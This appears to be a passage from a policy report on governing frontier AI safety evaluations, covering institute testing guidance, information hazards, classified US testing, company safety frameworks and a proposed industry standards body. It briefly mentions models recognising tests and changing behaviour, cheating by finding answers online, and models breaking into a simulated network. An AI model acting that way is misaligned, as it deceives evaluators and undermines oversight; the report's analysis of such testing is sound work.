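Its most concrete advice, on elicitation, is that evaluators should divide the test questions into three separate sets. They should examine two to five questions closely to see how the model behaves, use 70 to 80 per cent to improve their prompts and settings, and leave the remaining 20 to 30 per cent untouched until the final run. Otherwise a team could keep adjusting its prompts to fit particular questions and report a score that the model would not achieve on new ones. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each set is usually what matters.

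Evaluators should also keep complete logs, including those of any automated grader, and record the exact version of the model, the provider and the code. They should compare a sample of the grader's marks with human marks and note whether the model's safeguards were on. The Network asks them to look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and for signs that the model has recognised a test and changed its behaviour.

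### Is any of it specific enough to follow?

The eight principles are too general to work as a standard. Two laboratories could both claim to follow them and run completely different tests.

The guidance document comes closer, because an auditor could check whether an evaluator had kept the final questions separate, saved the logs and validated the grader. But it leaves the choice of benchmark, the number of attempts and the amount of elicitation to the evaluator, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Two teams that followed it carefully could still report a gap like the one on SQuAD2.0, although a reader could now see where it came from. In the classification of standards by purpose, the document is a measurement standard with some process rules, and it sets no level of performance that a model must reach or stay below.

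Much of the content comes from the United States. The Network built the document on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and repeatedly refers readers to that draft for more detail. NIST had already said that the consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The United States therefore seems to have had more influence on the guidance than on the two exercises it missed. The three-way split of questions comes from a protocol of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

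There is little evidence of adoption so far, though the guidance has been available for only a few months. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources posted it online in July as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), but neither the department nor the British institute named a developer, testing company or regulator that had committed to following it. Researchers do use the earlier work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites the reports on the multilingual and agent exercises, but this doesn't show that test laboratories have changed their procedures.

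The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluation results are valid and reproducible, a requirement the Network cites in a footnote to its guidance. An evaluator who kept the records the guidance recommends would already have some of this evidence, but the Network does not claim that following the guidance would satisfy the code.

The public work contains even less about severe risks. The cyber strand is the clearest exception, but it used puzzles and two open models to study testing methods and did not try to establish whether any model was dangerous. None of the three exercises tested for help with biological or chemical weapons, or for loss of human control. Fraud and leaked passwords are real harms, but they do not distinguish frontier safety from ordinary product safety.

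The guidance also leaves out most of the relevant methods. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need specialist expertise, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It excludes human uplift studies too, which compare what people can do with and without a model. The biological test described earlier would need such a study. The guidance would help with a preliminary biology quiz, but for uplift it refers readers to separate suggestions from RAND, an American research organisation.

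Better general measurement still has some value for severe risks. A program that misreads answers, or a grader that accepts harmful ones, could hide a dangerous ability as easily as distort a mathematics score. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she also wants its institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, so that more countries have a say in what they measure. After Seoul, the members planned further technical guidance, with particular attention to agents, which their first document had left out.

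## Which safety evaluations must stay secret, and who may see them?

Some of the methods the Network's guidance leaves out could help an attacker if they became public. But publishing some parts of an evaluation would do no harm.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "information hazard" its usual meaning in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. His definition covers true information that causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it.

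Several of his categories apply to tests of AI models. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from an expert pointing to something already public, which saves an attacker time in choosing among thousands of possible approaches. The biological test described earlier could create all three, because its questions contain details, its design rests on an idea of how an attack might work, and publishing it would show readers which parts the experts take seriously.

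How hazardous information is depends on who reads it. A state that has nuclear weapons learns much less from a nuclear weapon design than a state that has none. Defenders may also need the information, since they can't fix a weakness they don't know about.

### Which parts are dangerous to disclose?

| Part of the evaluation | What publication could give an attacker | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| General method, such as how many attempts to allow | Almost nothing | Low |
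| Threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to harm | Ideas about which routes experts find plausible | Low in outline, higher in detail |
| Test questions | Specific facts, and a guide to what is worth asking | Low for most subjects, high for weapons |
| Elicitation techniques | Ways to get more out of a model | Moderate, higher if they defeat safeguards |
| Detailed results | Which model to use for which task | High while people can use the model |
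| Unpatched vulnerabilities | A way into a real system | Highest, until a fix is in place |

This ranking is rough. A detailed threat model for a weapon could be more dangerous than the results of an easy test.

Institutes already publish general methods. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote that institutes could share such software at very low risk, along with decisions about which models to test and what to test them for. They expected institutes to be more reluctant to share elicitation techniques, because others could use these to build more powerful systems.

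Governments can warn people about a vulnerability without describing it. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies confirmed that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies did not name the affected systems. They saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged industry to upgrade faster. A bank reading the statement would learn that it should hurry, but not which of its systems are weak.

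UK AISI's Zero Energy test shows how much an evaluator can publish about a dangerous capability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI published the typical time and cost of a successful attack ($168 for the newer Astra model) but described the defences in general terms.

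AISI also published the test's limitations. It had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. These facts let readers judge how much the result means without learning how to repeat the attack. AISI called its findings a floor, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said the models could probably do more than it had shared.

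### Other reasons for secrecy

Evaluators keep some harmless questions secret too. If a set of school mathematics problems appears online, a developer may collect it with other training data, and its next model can score well because it was trained on the answers. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* adds that people could manipulate the tests if they knew the details of the institute's methods. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes an American platform that will grade models on exclusive data, which should give more reliable scores, provided developers can't train on the data.

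Companies want to protect trade secrets, and an institute that tests an unreleased model may learn about its architecture. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they know the institute will share the results with others.

The United States is building a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the classification to concern that a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations.

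Each of these reasons for secrecy excludes a different group, and none of those groups consists simply of non-allied countries. Evaluators have to hide a mathematics test from every developer, American or Chinese, but they could safely show it to a foreign government that didn't pass it on. A company mainly wants to hide its architecture from competitors, some of which are in the same country. An intelligence agency may want to hide its methods even from friendly governments.

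Some evaluations must also stay secret longer than others. Evaluators can publish a mathematics test once they stop using it, but questions about weapons may stay dangerous for decades.

### Closed testing in the United States

CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for companies on testing commercial AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, because refusals may hide what a model can do.

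CAISI also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose experts from several agencies give CAISI regular feedback. Evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including evaluations of Chinese models. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements. The announcement contained no test questions or results, so information hazards can't explain its removal. Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who would control model evaluation.

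Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He accepted the need for security but asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publication by November (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

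*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a more secretive process for cyber capabilities. It directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

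The White House has also withheld the framework that explains how companies take part, although the order doesn't classify it. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. Neither fact seems useful to an attacker.

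### Testing for nuclear risks

There are stronger grounds for keeping nuclear evaluations secret. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has worked with the national laboratories in a Top Secret setting to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society describes the NNSA and the laboratories as the only parts of the US government that had regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models.

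Anthropic and the NNSA also developed classifiers, programs that flag conversations that seem to be about dangerous nuclear work, and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The tests stay secret, but other companies can use the safeguard that came out of them, and the public can learn that the partnership exists, what risk it covers and roughly what it has produced.

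### Closed testing in the United Kingdom

UK AISI gets access to some models before release. Under an April 2024 agreement, it and its American counterpart test models jointly and share access to them. UK AISI publishes selected results and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information. In its research agenda, it says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives.

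Even so, AISI has published much more than the Americans have since June. An early AISI post mentions results for four language models and the software for running evaluations. A later AISI comparison of open and closed models explained in general terms how its simulated networks work. The Zero Energy results appeared while CAISI was still silent, so the difference seems to come partly from policy, not just from the danger of the material.

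### Does secrecy rule out ISO/IEC?

Advocates of closed venues argue that safety tests can contain dangerous material, which cannot go into ISO/IEC drafts because those drafts circulate to dozens of national bodies, including China's. They conclude that the United States and its allies must write frontier safety standards among themselves.

ISO/IEC circulates drafts widely, and anyone can buy the finished standard. A detailed biological weapons test therefore cannot be an ISO/IEC standard, and neither can the NSA's benchmark while it is classified. ANSI, the American standards body, nevertheless told the standards community that the benchmarking process was particularly relevant to them (ANSI, 2026).

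But the same problem affects any published standard, whoever writes it. China isn't a member of the Network, but anyone in China can read its guidance online. If the finished text is safe to publish, its content is a weak reason to keep Chinese experts out of the drafting. The discussions may be more sensitive than the text, because experts explain their proposals with examples from their own work. They could leave those examples out or discuss them in a separate closed meeting.

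Much of what a frontier standard needs to cover isn't dangerous to disclose. A process standard could specify who has the authority to stop a launch and when a developer must retest a model. A reporting format could require the records that the Network's guidance already recommends, and a note of what the evaluator withheld. Security levels for model weights needn't describe any company's defences, just as ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for information security without disclosing how any particular organisation protects itself.

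### Who may see the rest?

Alliance membership is a poor test of who should see the dangerous parts of safety evaluations, and the United States doesn't apply it consistently. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the testing framework, so even US allies didn't know what it contained. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

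The Network is probably too large for the most sensitive work. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes that already exchange intelligence and have secure facilities. Only four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, although others have their own arrangements with the United States.

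A rival might sometimes be a safer reader than a friendly state. China already has nuclear weapons, so a carefully limited exchange about how to stop models from helping others build them might add little to its capabilities. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks may be the easiest topics for starting technical talks between the United States and China, because neither wants dangerous capabilities to spread to third parties. It considers cyber much more sensitive, given Chinese operations against American infrastructure. The United States could therefore have good reason to discuss nuclear safeguards with China while keeping its cyber benchmark secret.

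It would make more sense to decide access by what each reader needs the material for, whether they can protect it, and what harm they could do with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends something similar for the American framework: that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on their function, since companies currently cannot tell whether they qualify.

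### Does a method reveal too much?

A defender of closed venues could reply that even a test's method reveals what a state fears or can do. If the NSA published its threshold, a foreign agency might learn roughly what level of attack American defences can handle. A test based on the NSA's own techniques could expose those techniques. Gaps in testing could also be informative, because a state may not have noticed a risk it never tests for.

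This reply is convincing for cyber thresholds and detailed threat models but much weaker for general methods. Governments already say publicly that they worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a rule that evaluators must record the number of attempts reveals nothing new about either fear.

A more serious worry is that someone could combine many harmless details to work out a secret. An agency could reduce that risk by reviewing each document alongside what it has already published, as UK AISI presumably does when it selects results. The review might lead it to cut a paragraph or delay a report, but it wouldn't justify closing a whole field of standards.

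### Public standards with restricted annexes

A standard could also have a public part and a restricted part, as in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that includes both the United States and China, publishes its security standards in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention but keeps detailed guidance on applying them in a separate, restricted manual. A universal body can therefore handle some sensitive material, though airport security guidance is much less sensitive than an AI evaluation for biological weapons risks.

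For the biological test, the public part could define the terms, the kind of tester, the treatment of safeguards and the format of the report. The restricted part would contain the questions and the marking guide. ISO/IEC would have trouble holding the restricted part itself, because national bodies could hardly vote for requirements they weren't allowed to read. It could instead publish rules for a restricted question set held by a national agency or a secure laboratory. The rules could cover who may write the questions, how experts check them and when to replace them.

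Each country could then keep its own questions, but the results might not be comparable. A model might pass in London and fail in Washington because the American questions were harder. The two institutes could compare the difficulty of their questions by running the same older model on both sets. That would help, but the sets might still differ in ways that mattered only for newer models.

### Who checks a secret test?

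Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes. In the Network's pilot, the institutes traced the error in Singapore's score by comparing code and transcripts. A classified benchmark could contain a similar error, and few people would be able to notice it. If the error made a dangerous model look weak, the agency might approve the model.

Companies can't easily tell whether the government is treating them consistently. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds, which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that detailed cyber benchmarks could guide attackers, but points out that if the process is fully confidential, customers, researchers and smaller developers can't check how the government applies its rules.

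The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The independent review would take extra time and resources, but it would give people outside the NSA a chance to catch errors. It would do less to reassure foreign governments, because the assessors would be American and work under contract to the Department of Defense.

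Technical methods may help with part of the problem. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a project by CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. In principle, such methods could keep the developer's model hidden from the tester and the tester's questions hidden from the developer. An agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before testing so that a cleared inspector could later confirm that nobody had changed them, but neither method would show whether the questions were good.

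Even when a test is secret, outsiders can check the rules around it if the government releases them. The Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit, sued for information about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the Trump administration in September 2026. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

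## How do company forums set frontier safety practice?

A developer has usually assessed its model under its own rules before any government tests it. Most leading developers publish these rules as a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the worst risks, explains how the company tests for them and says what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. One company began the practice in 2023, and California made it a legal requirement about two years later.

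### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), more than a dozen had done so by June 2025, including all six of the forum's members.

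The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, but the meaning of "threshold" changed from one document to the next. The Frontier Model Forum described thresholds in two different ways within five months, first in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds and then in its June report.

| Document | Date | What a threshold does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Puts a model under stricter rules if it makes catastrophic misuse much more likely than search engines or textbooks do, or shows early signs of autonomy |
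| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Marks the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | February 2025 | Shows when a model's possible risks call for closer inspection, and sometimes for stronger safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum report | June 2025 | First identifies a dangerous ability, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release or train further once it has safeguards |
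| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Sorts each risk into measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached |
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | Identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, by a method the developer must publish |

Anthropic's original wording gave testers a baseline for comparison. In the biological test described earlier, a model would cross the threshold if it helped an attacker much more than a textbook could. The Seoul commitments dropped the comparison and let each company set its own thresholds. That made them easier to sign, and the first signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Signatories still committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

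The FMF's June report describes two thresholds. A model crosses the first, which the FMF calls an "enabling capability threshold", if it can, for example, guide a novice past a difficult step in making a weapon. The developer then adds safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, and checks the model against the second threshold, for acceptable training or deployment. A model with a dangerous ability can therefore still be released if it meets the second threshold with safeguards in place.

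The second threshold is harder to set because developers disagree about what to measure the risk against. Some use a fixed level of risk from a particular date. Others ask how much risk their model adds to what is already available, so if a competitor releases a similar model with weak safeguards, they can argue that their own adds very little. The FMF warns that this could lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in the danger everyone accepts. It also warns that a fixed level could hold back careful developers while others carry on, and leaves the question open.

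The European Commission began work on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024 and published the final text in July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. It is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers still propose their own tiers under the code, but they have to justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

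California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and then follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. New York has passed a similar law. Neither California nor the EU set a common danger threshold, so a developer with a lax threshold could comply more easily than one with a strict one. California also asks developers to describe how they consider national and international standards and industry consensus on best practice. An FMF report could therefore influence what the state expects of a careful developer, even though no public body approved it.

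The Frontier Model Forum has tried to narrow the differences for biology. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) claimed an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Researchers are also looking for ways to bring company practice into formal standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks with existing risk management standards and recommends what a future standard for frontier AI should take from each.

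### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum is legally a US trade association, but it does not lobby. Member fees fund it, and its *Our mission* describes a board of representatives from the member companies. Four of the six board members in late 2025 had job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The forum had operating revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, which would not pay for much testing of its own.

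A company that wants to join has to meet criteria set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. It must:

- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge the risks publicly and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

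Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is advice. The forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports up to July 2026. The technical reports cover capability tests, thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risks. The report on thresholds mainly surveys what members already do and leaves them free to differ. Applied to the biological test, it explains why a developer needs a threshold and how others have written theirs, but it doesn't supply one.

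One of the briefs addresses secrecy by proposing three tiers of information about biological tests, one for the public, one for trusted experts and one that the developer keeps to itself. Members have also funded test material through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme they support with several philanthropies. One grant went to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of them with photographs or microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can access it. A second grantee has written about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons and, in late 2025, was withholding them pending a review for information hazards.

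Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information privately. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). A member that finds a new jailbreak can warn the others without publishing it. Participation is voluntary. Lawyers from the companies spent about a year helping to define what members could share.

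The forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the world needed trusted ways to get information out of the industry (Meserole, 2026). So far, most of the sensitive material seems to have moved between companies. In February the forum was still planning a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and said it would build further channels to governments "as needed".

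### Have members changed their conduct?

All six members have published safety frameworks, but the forum may not have caused this. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before all six made their promises in Seoul. Companies also have to show some commitment to safety to join, so a good record among members could reflect which companies the forum admits.

The best direct evidence is the Frontier Model Forum's own *Progress Update* from February 2026, which reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models and systems. The forum also used the exchange to produce guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no example of a member changing a safeguard or delaying a release.

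This is weak evidence, though confidentiality makes stronger evidence hard to publish. An independent auditor could check whether members fixed a jailbreak sooner when another member had reported it, and publish only the average time. That would be better evidence of conduct than another count of published frameworks.

### The plan for SAFA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a body with more power over testing. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies were already in talks before Anthropic's chief executive,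 Dario Amodei, called on them in September to coordinate (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. SAFA would lack this government oversight, and nobody has proposed a way to make developers join. Its enforcement powers are also undecided, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

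The companies first sought a version with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had also publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report based on The Information's sources.

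SAFA would have four main tasks:

1. supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
2. writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. spelling out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
4. certifying independent auditors.

The third task could matter most for the frameworks. If two companies both promise to "pause" when a model crosses a threshold, SAFA could specify whether that means stopping training or only postponing the launch.

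The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already tests models for the US government, but some people in the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex ones. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders also question CAISI's technical expertise. Some members of the group want SAFA to run tests that supplement CAISI's. Under a clear division of work, CAISI might keep the classified work while SAFA takes responsibility for the methods and auditors that companies use every day. Without a clear division, a developer could be tested twice for the same danger and get conflicting results.

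It is also unclear which developers would be covered. The group expected the first round to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, but a more capable model could bring them in later. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide who is covered, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could influence when their competitors have to submit to a test the three companies helped design.

SAFA does not appear to have launched. Neither the companies nor any major news outlet seems to have announced a launch since The Information reported the plan in late September 2026. The group was then still discussing candidates for chief executive and had not yet approached some of them.

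### The White House accord

A few days after news of SAFA broke, President Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. The 308-word agreement calls for leading developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026).

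Officials later met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to agree on dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for them are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

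The accord overlaps with SAFA's plans, but companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, and SAFA may not exist by then, let alone have certified anyone. The first auditors will probably use methods they have agreed on with the companies paying them, so their findings may be hard to compare.

The accord includes Meta, which has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat summarises Meta's view as each company taking responsibility for the safety of its own products. The accord fits that view fairly well because every company sets up its own controls. It would fit much less well if the administration later required all companies to use the same tests.

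### Should the companies write the rules?

Developers know things that outsiders don't, because their staff work with unreleased models, see which safeguards fail and can look through records of real misuse. An ISO/IEC committee would have to persuade them to share this information, while the FMF already has an agreement to share it. Companies can also move quickly. The FMF published four technical reports between April and August 2025, and by mid-2026 it had issued guidance on securing AI agents.

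But the same companies lose money when a rule delays a launch, so they have a reason to prefer tests they expect to pass and thresholds they don't expect to reach soon. Safety and commercial advantage can also coincide. In February 2026, the FMF published a brief on "adversarial distillation", in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model without permission. This could spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards. It could also produce a cheaper competitor, so members would want to stop it even if it posed no safety risk.

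The companies' best reply is that they asked for government oversight and didn't get it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has called for the US government to set formal standards and create a regulator. It's hard to see why companies that only wanted to protect themselves would ask for a regulator. Still, a company can sincerely want regulation and also want a large part in writing it. Government oversight would have limited the companies' influence, but the current plan for SAFA drops that oversight and leaves them in charge.

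Competitors worry that the rules will keep them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but objects to how few companies get to write them. Audits and the staff to handle them are a bigger burden for a start-up than for Google. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor users or withdraw a model once people have downloaded the weights, so they could never meet a standard that depended on either.

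A capability threshold would partly address this objection by exempting weaker models. Leaving open developers out of the first round would also spare them the early costs, but they might then have no say in rules that could apply to them later. SAFA could reduce this problem by giving smaller and open developers votes on the benchmarks before any of their models reached the threshold.

Competition law is another difficulty. Regulators often accept agreements between competitors on a test method, because customers benefit from comparable results. An agreement to delay new models is much harder to defend, because it restricts what customers can buy. Amodei's September proposals came close to such an agreement, since he wanted companies to coordinate on safety standards as part of a plan to slow development. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements keep its information sharing within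 antitrust law. That sharing is narrower than what SAFA might do, and a body that could delay a competitor's release would probably need clearer legal authority.

Enforcement is another weakness. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He worried about how much freedom it gave companies when new generations of models were arriving within weeks of each other. His objection also applies to SAFA, because a company that disliked a result could leave, and SAFA would have nothing like FINRA's legal power over its members. The EU code and the California law show how governments can provide some of the missing enforcement while leaving much of the technical work to companies.

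### Are Chinese companies barred?

The FMF has no written rule excluding Chinese companies, and its published membership criteria don't mention any country. A leading Chinese developer could probably show that it builds frontier models, and several Chinese companies have made safety commitments that might help them meet the other criteria.

Admitting a Chinese company to the forum would be difficult in practice. A board of American companies oversees the forum, and members would have to trust a Chinese competitor with jailbreaks, attack methods and intelligence about hackers, some of whom may work for the Chinese state. A Chinese company might not want to join on those terms either. But the lack of Chinese members is poor evidence of a policy against China, because xAI, Mistral and Cohere aren't members either, and it isn't publicly known whether any Chinese company has applied.

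Amodei's plan is more explicit. According to Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, he wants common standards among "frontier companies in democracies", which would exclude Chinese companies by rule, however good their safety record. SAFA has not settled its membership. If it copied the FMF's criteria, it could later admit a Chinese company without changing its rules, which it could not do if it limited membership to companies in democracies. The FMF's planned trial with non-members would be an easier place to start, since the members could limit what they shared.

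An agreement open to everyone may still lack the main powers. In November 2026, Canada, France and several other states joined ten AI companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Cohere, which had accused them two months earlier of forming a cartel. Signatories plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format so that people can compare models (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The declaration is still open, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed at its launch (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

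## Did rivalry with China cause the move away from ISO/IEC?

The creation of the new venues and the choice of who may join them could have different causes. Rivalry with China is one explanation for both. On this account, the United States and its partners did not want to negotiate frontier safety with a rival, so they built forums that exclude China. The phrase "move away" is also slightly misleading, because SC 42 had done little on frontier safety before the institutes and company forums began.

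Four other explanations compete with rivalry, and each leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Americans leave bodies where China sits, and invitations follow alliances even when a rival has more expertise |
| ISO/IEC is slow | New venues take the fast-changing methods, ISO/IEC keeps general terms and management, and any quick partner is welcome |
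| Expertise and model access lie in a few institutions | Work starts inside the companies, and venues choose members who have tested advanced models |
| Some content is secret | Venues restrict the dangerous material and leave the rest open |
| Domestic politics shapes each institute | Institutes differ between countries and change when governments do |

All five explanations could be partly true. The most informative cases are those where they predict different outcomes, such as an ally with little expertise or a rival with a lot.

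### Export controls in standards meetings

The clearest evidence that rivalry drove Americans out of open standards work comes from export law, and it predates the AI safety institutes. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, put the Chinese company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to give a listed organisation most goods, software or technology covered by the export rules. BIS's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) notes that "technology" includes what people say aloud. An American engineer who explained a design with a Huawei engineer in the room might therefore have exported it illegally.

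In June 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let companies release low-level technology to Huawei within standards organisations. The change didn't reassure the companies, because others on the Entity List might also be present and standards bodies often don't ask participants who employs them. According to BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, which in turn began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* similarly describes companies that feared breaking the law by accident.

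BIS extended the exemption to every organisation on the list in September 2022, on three conditions:

- the technology or software is low-level, or specifically concerns cryptography;
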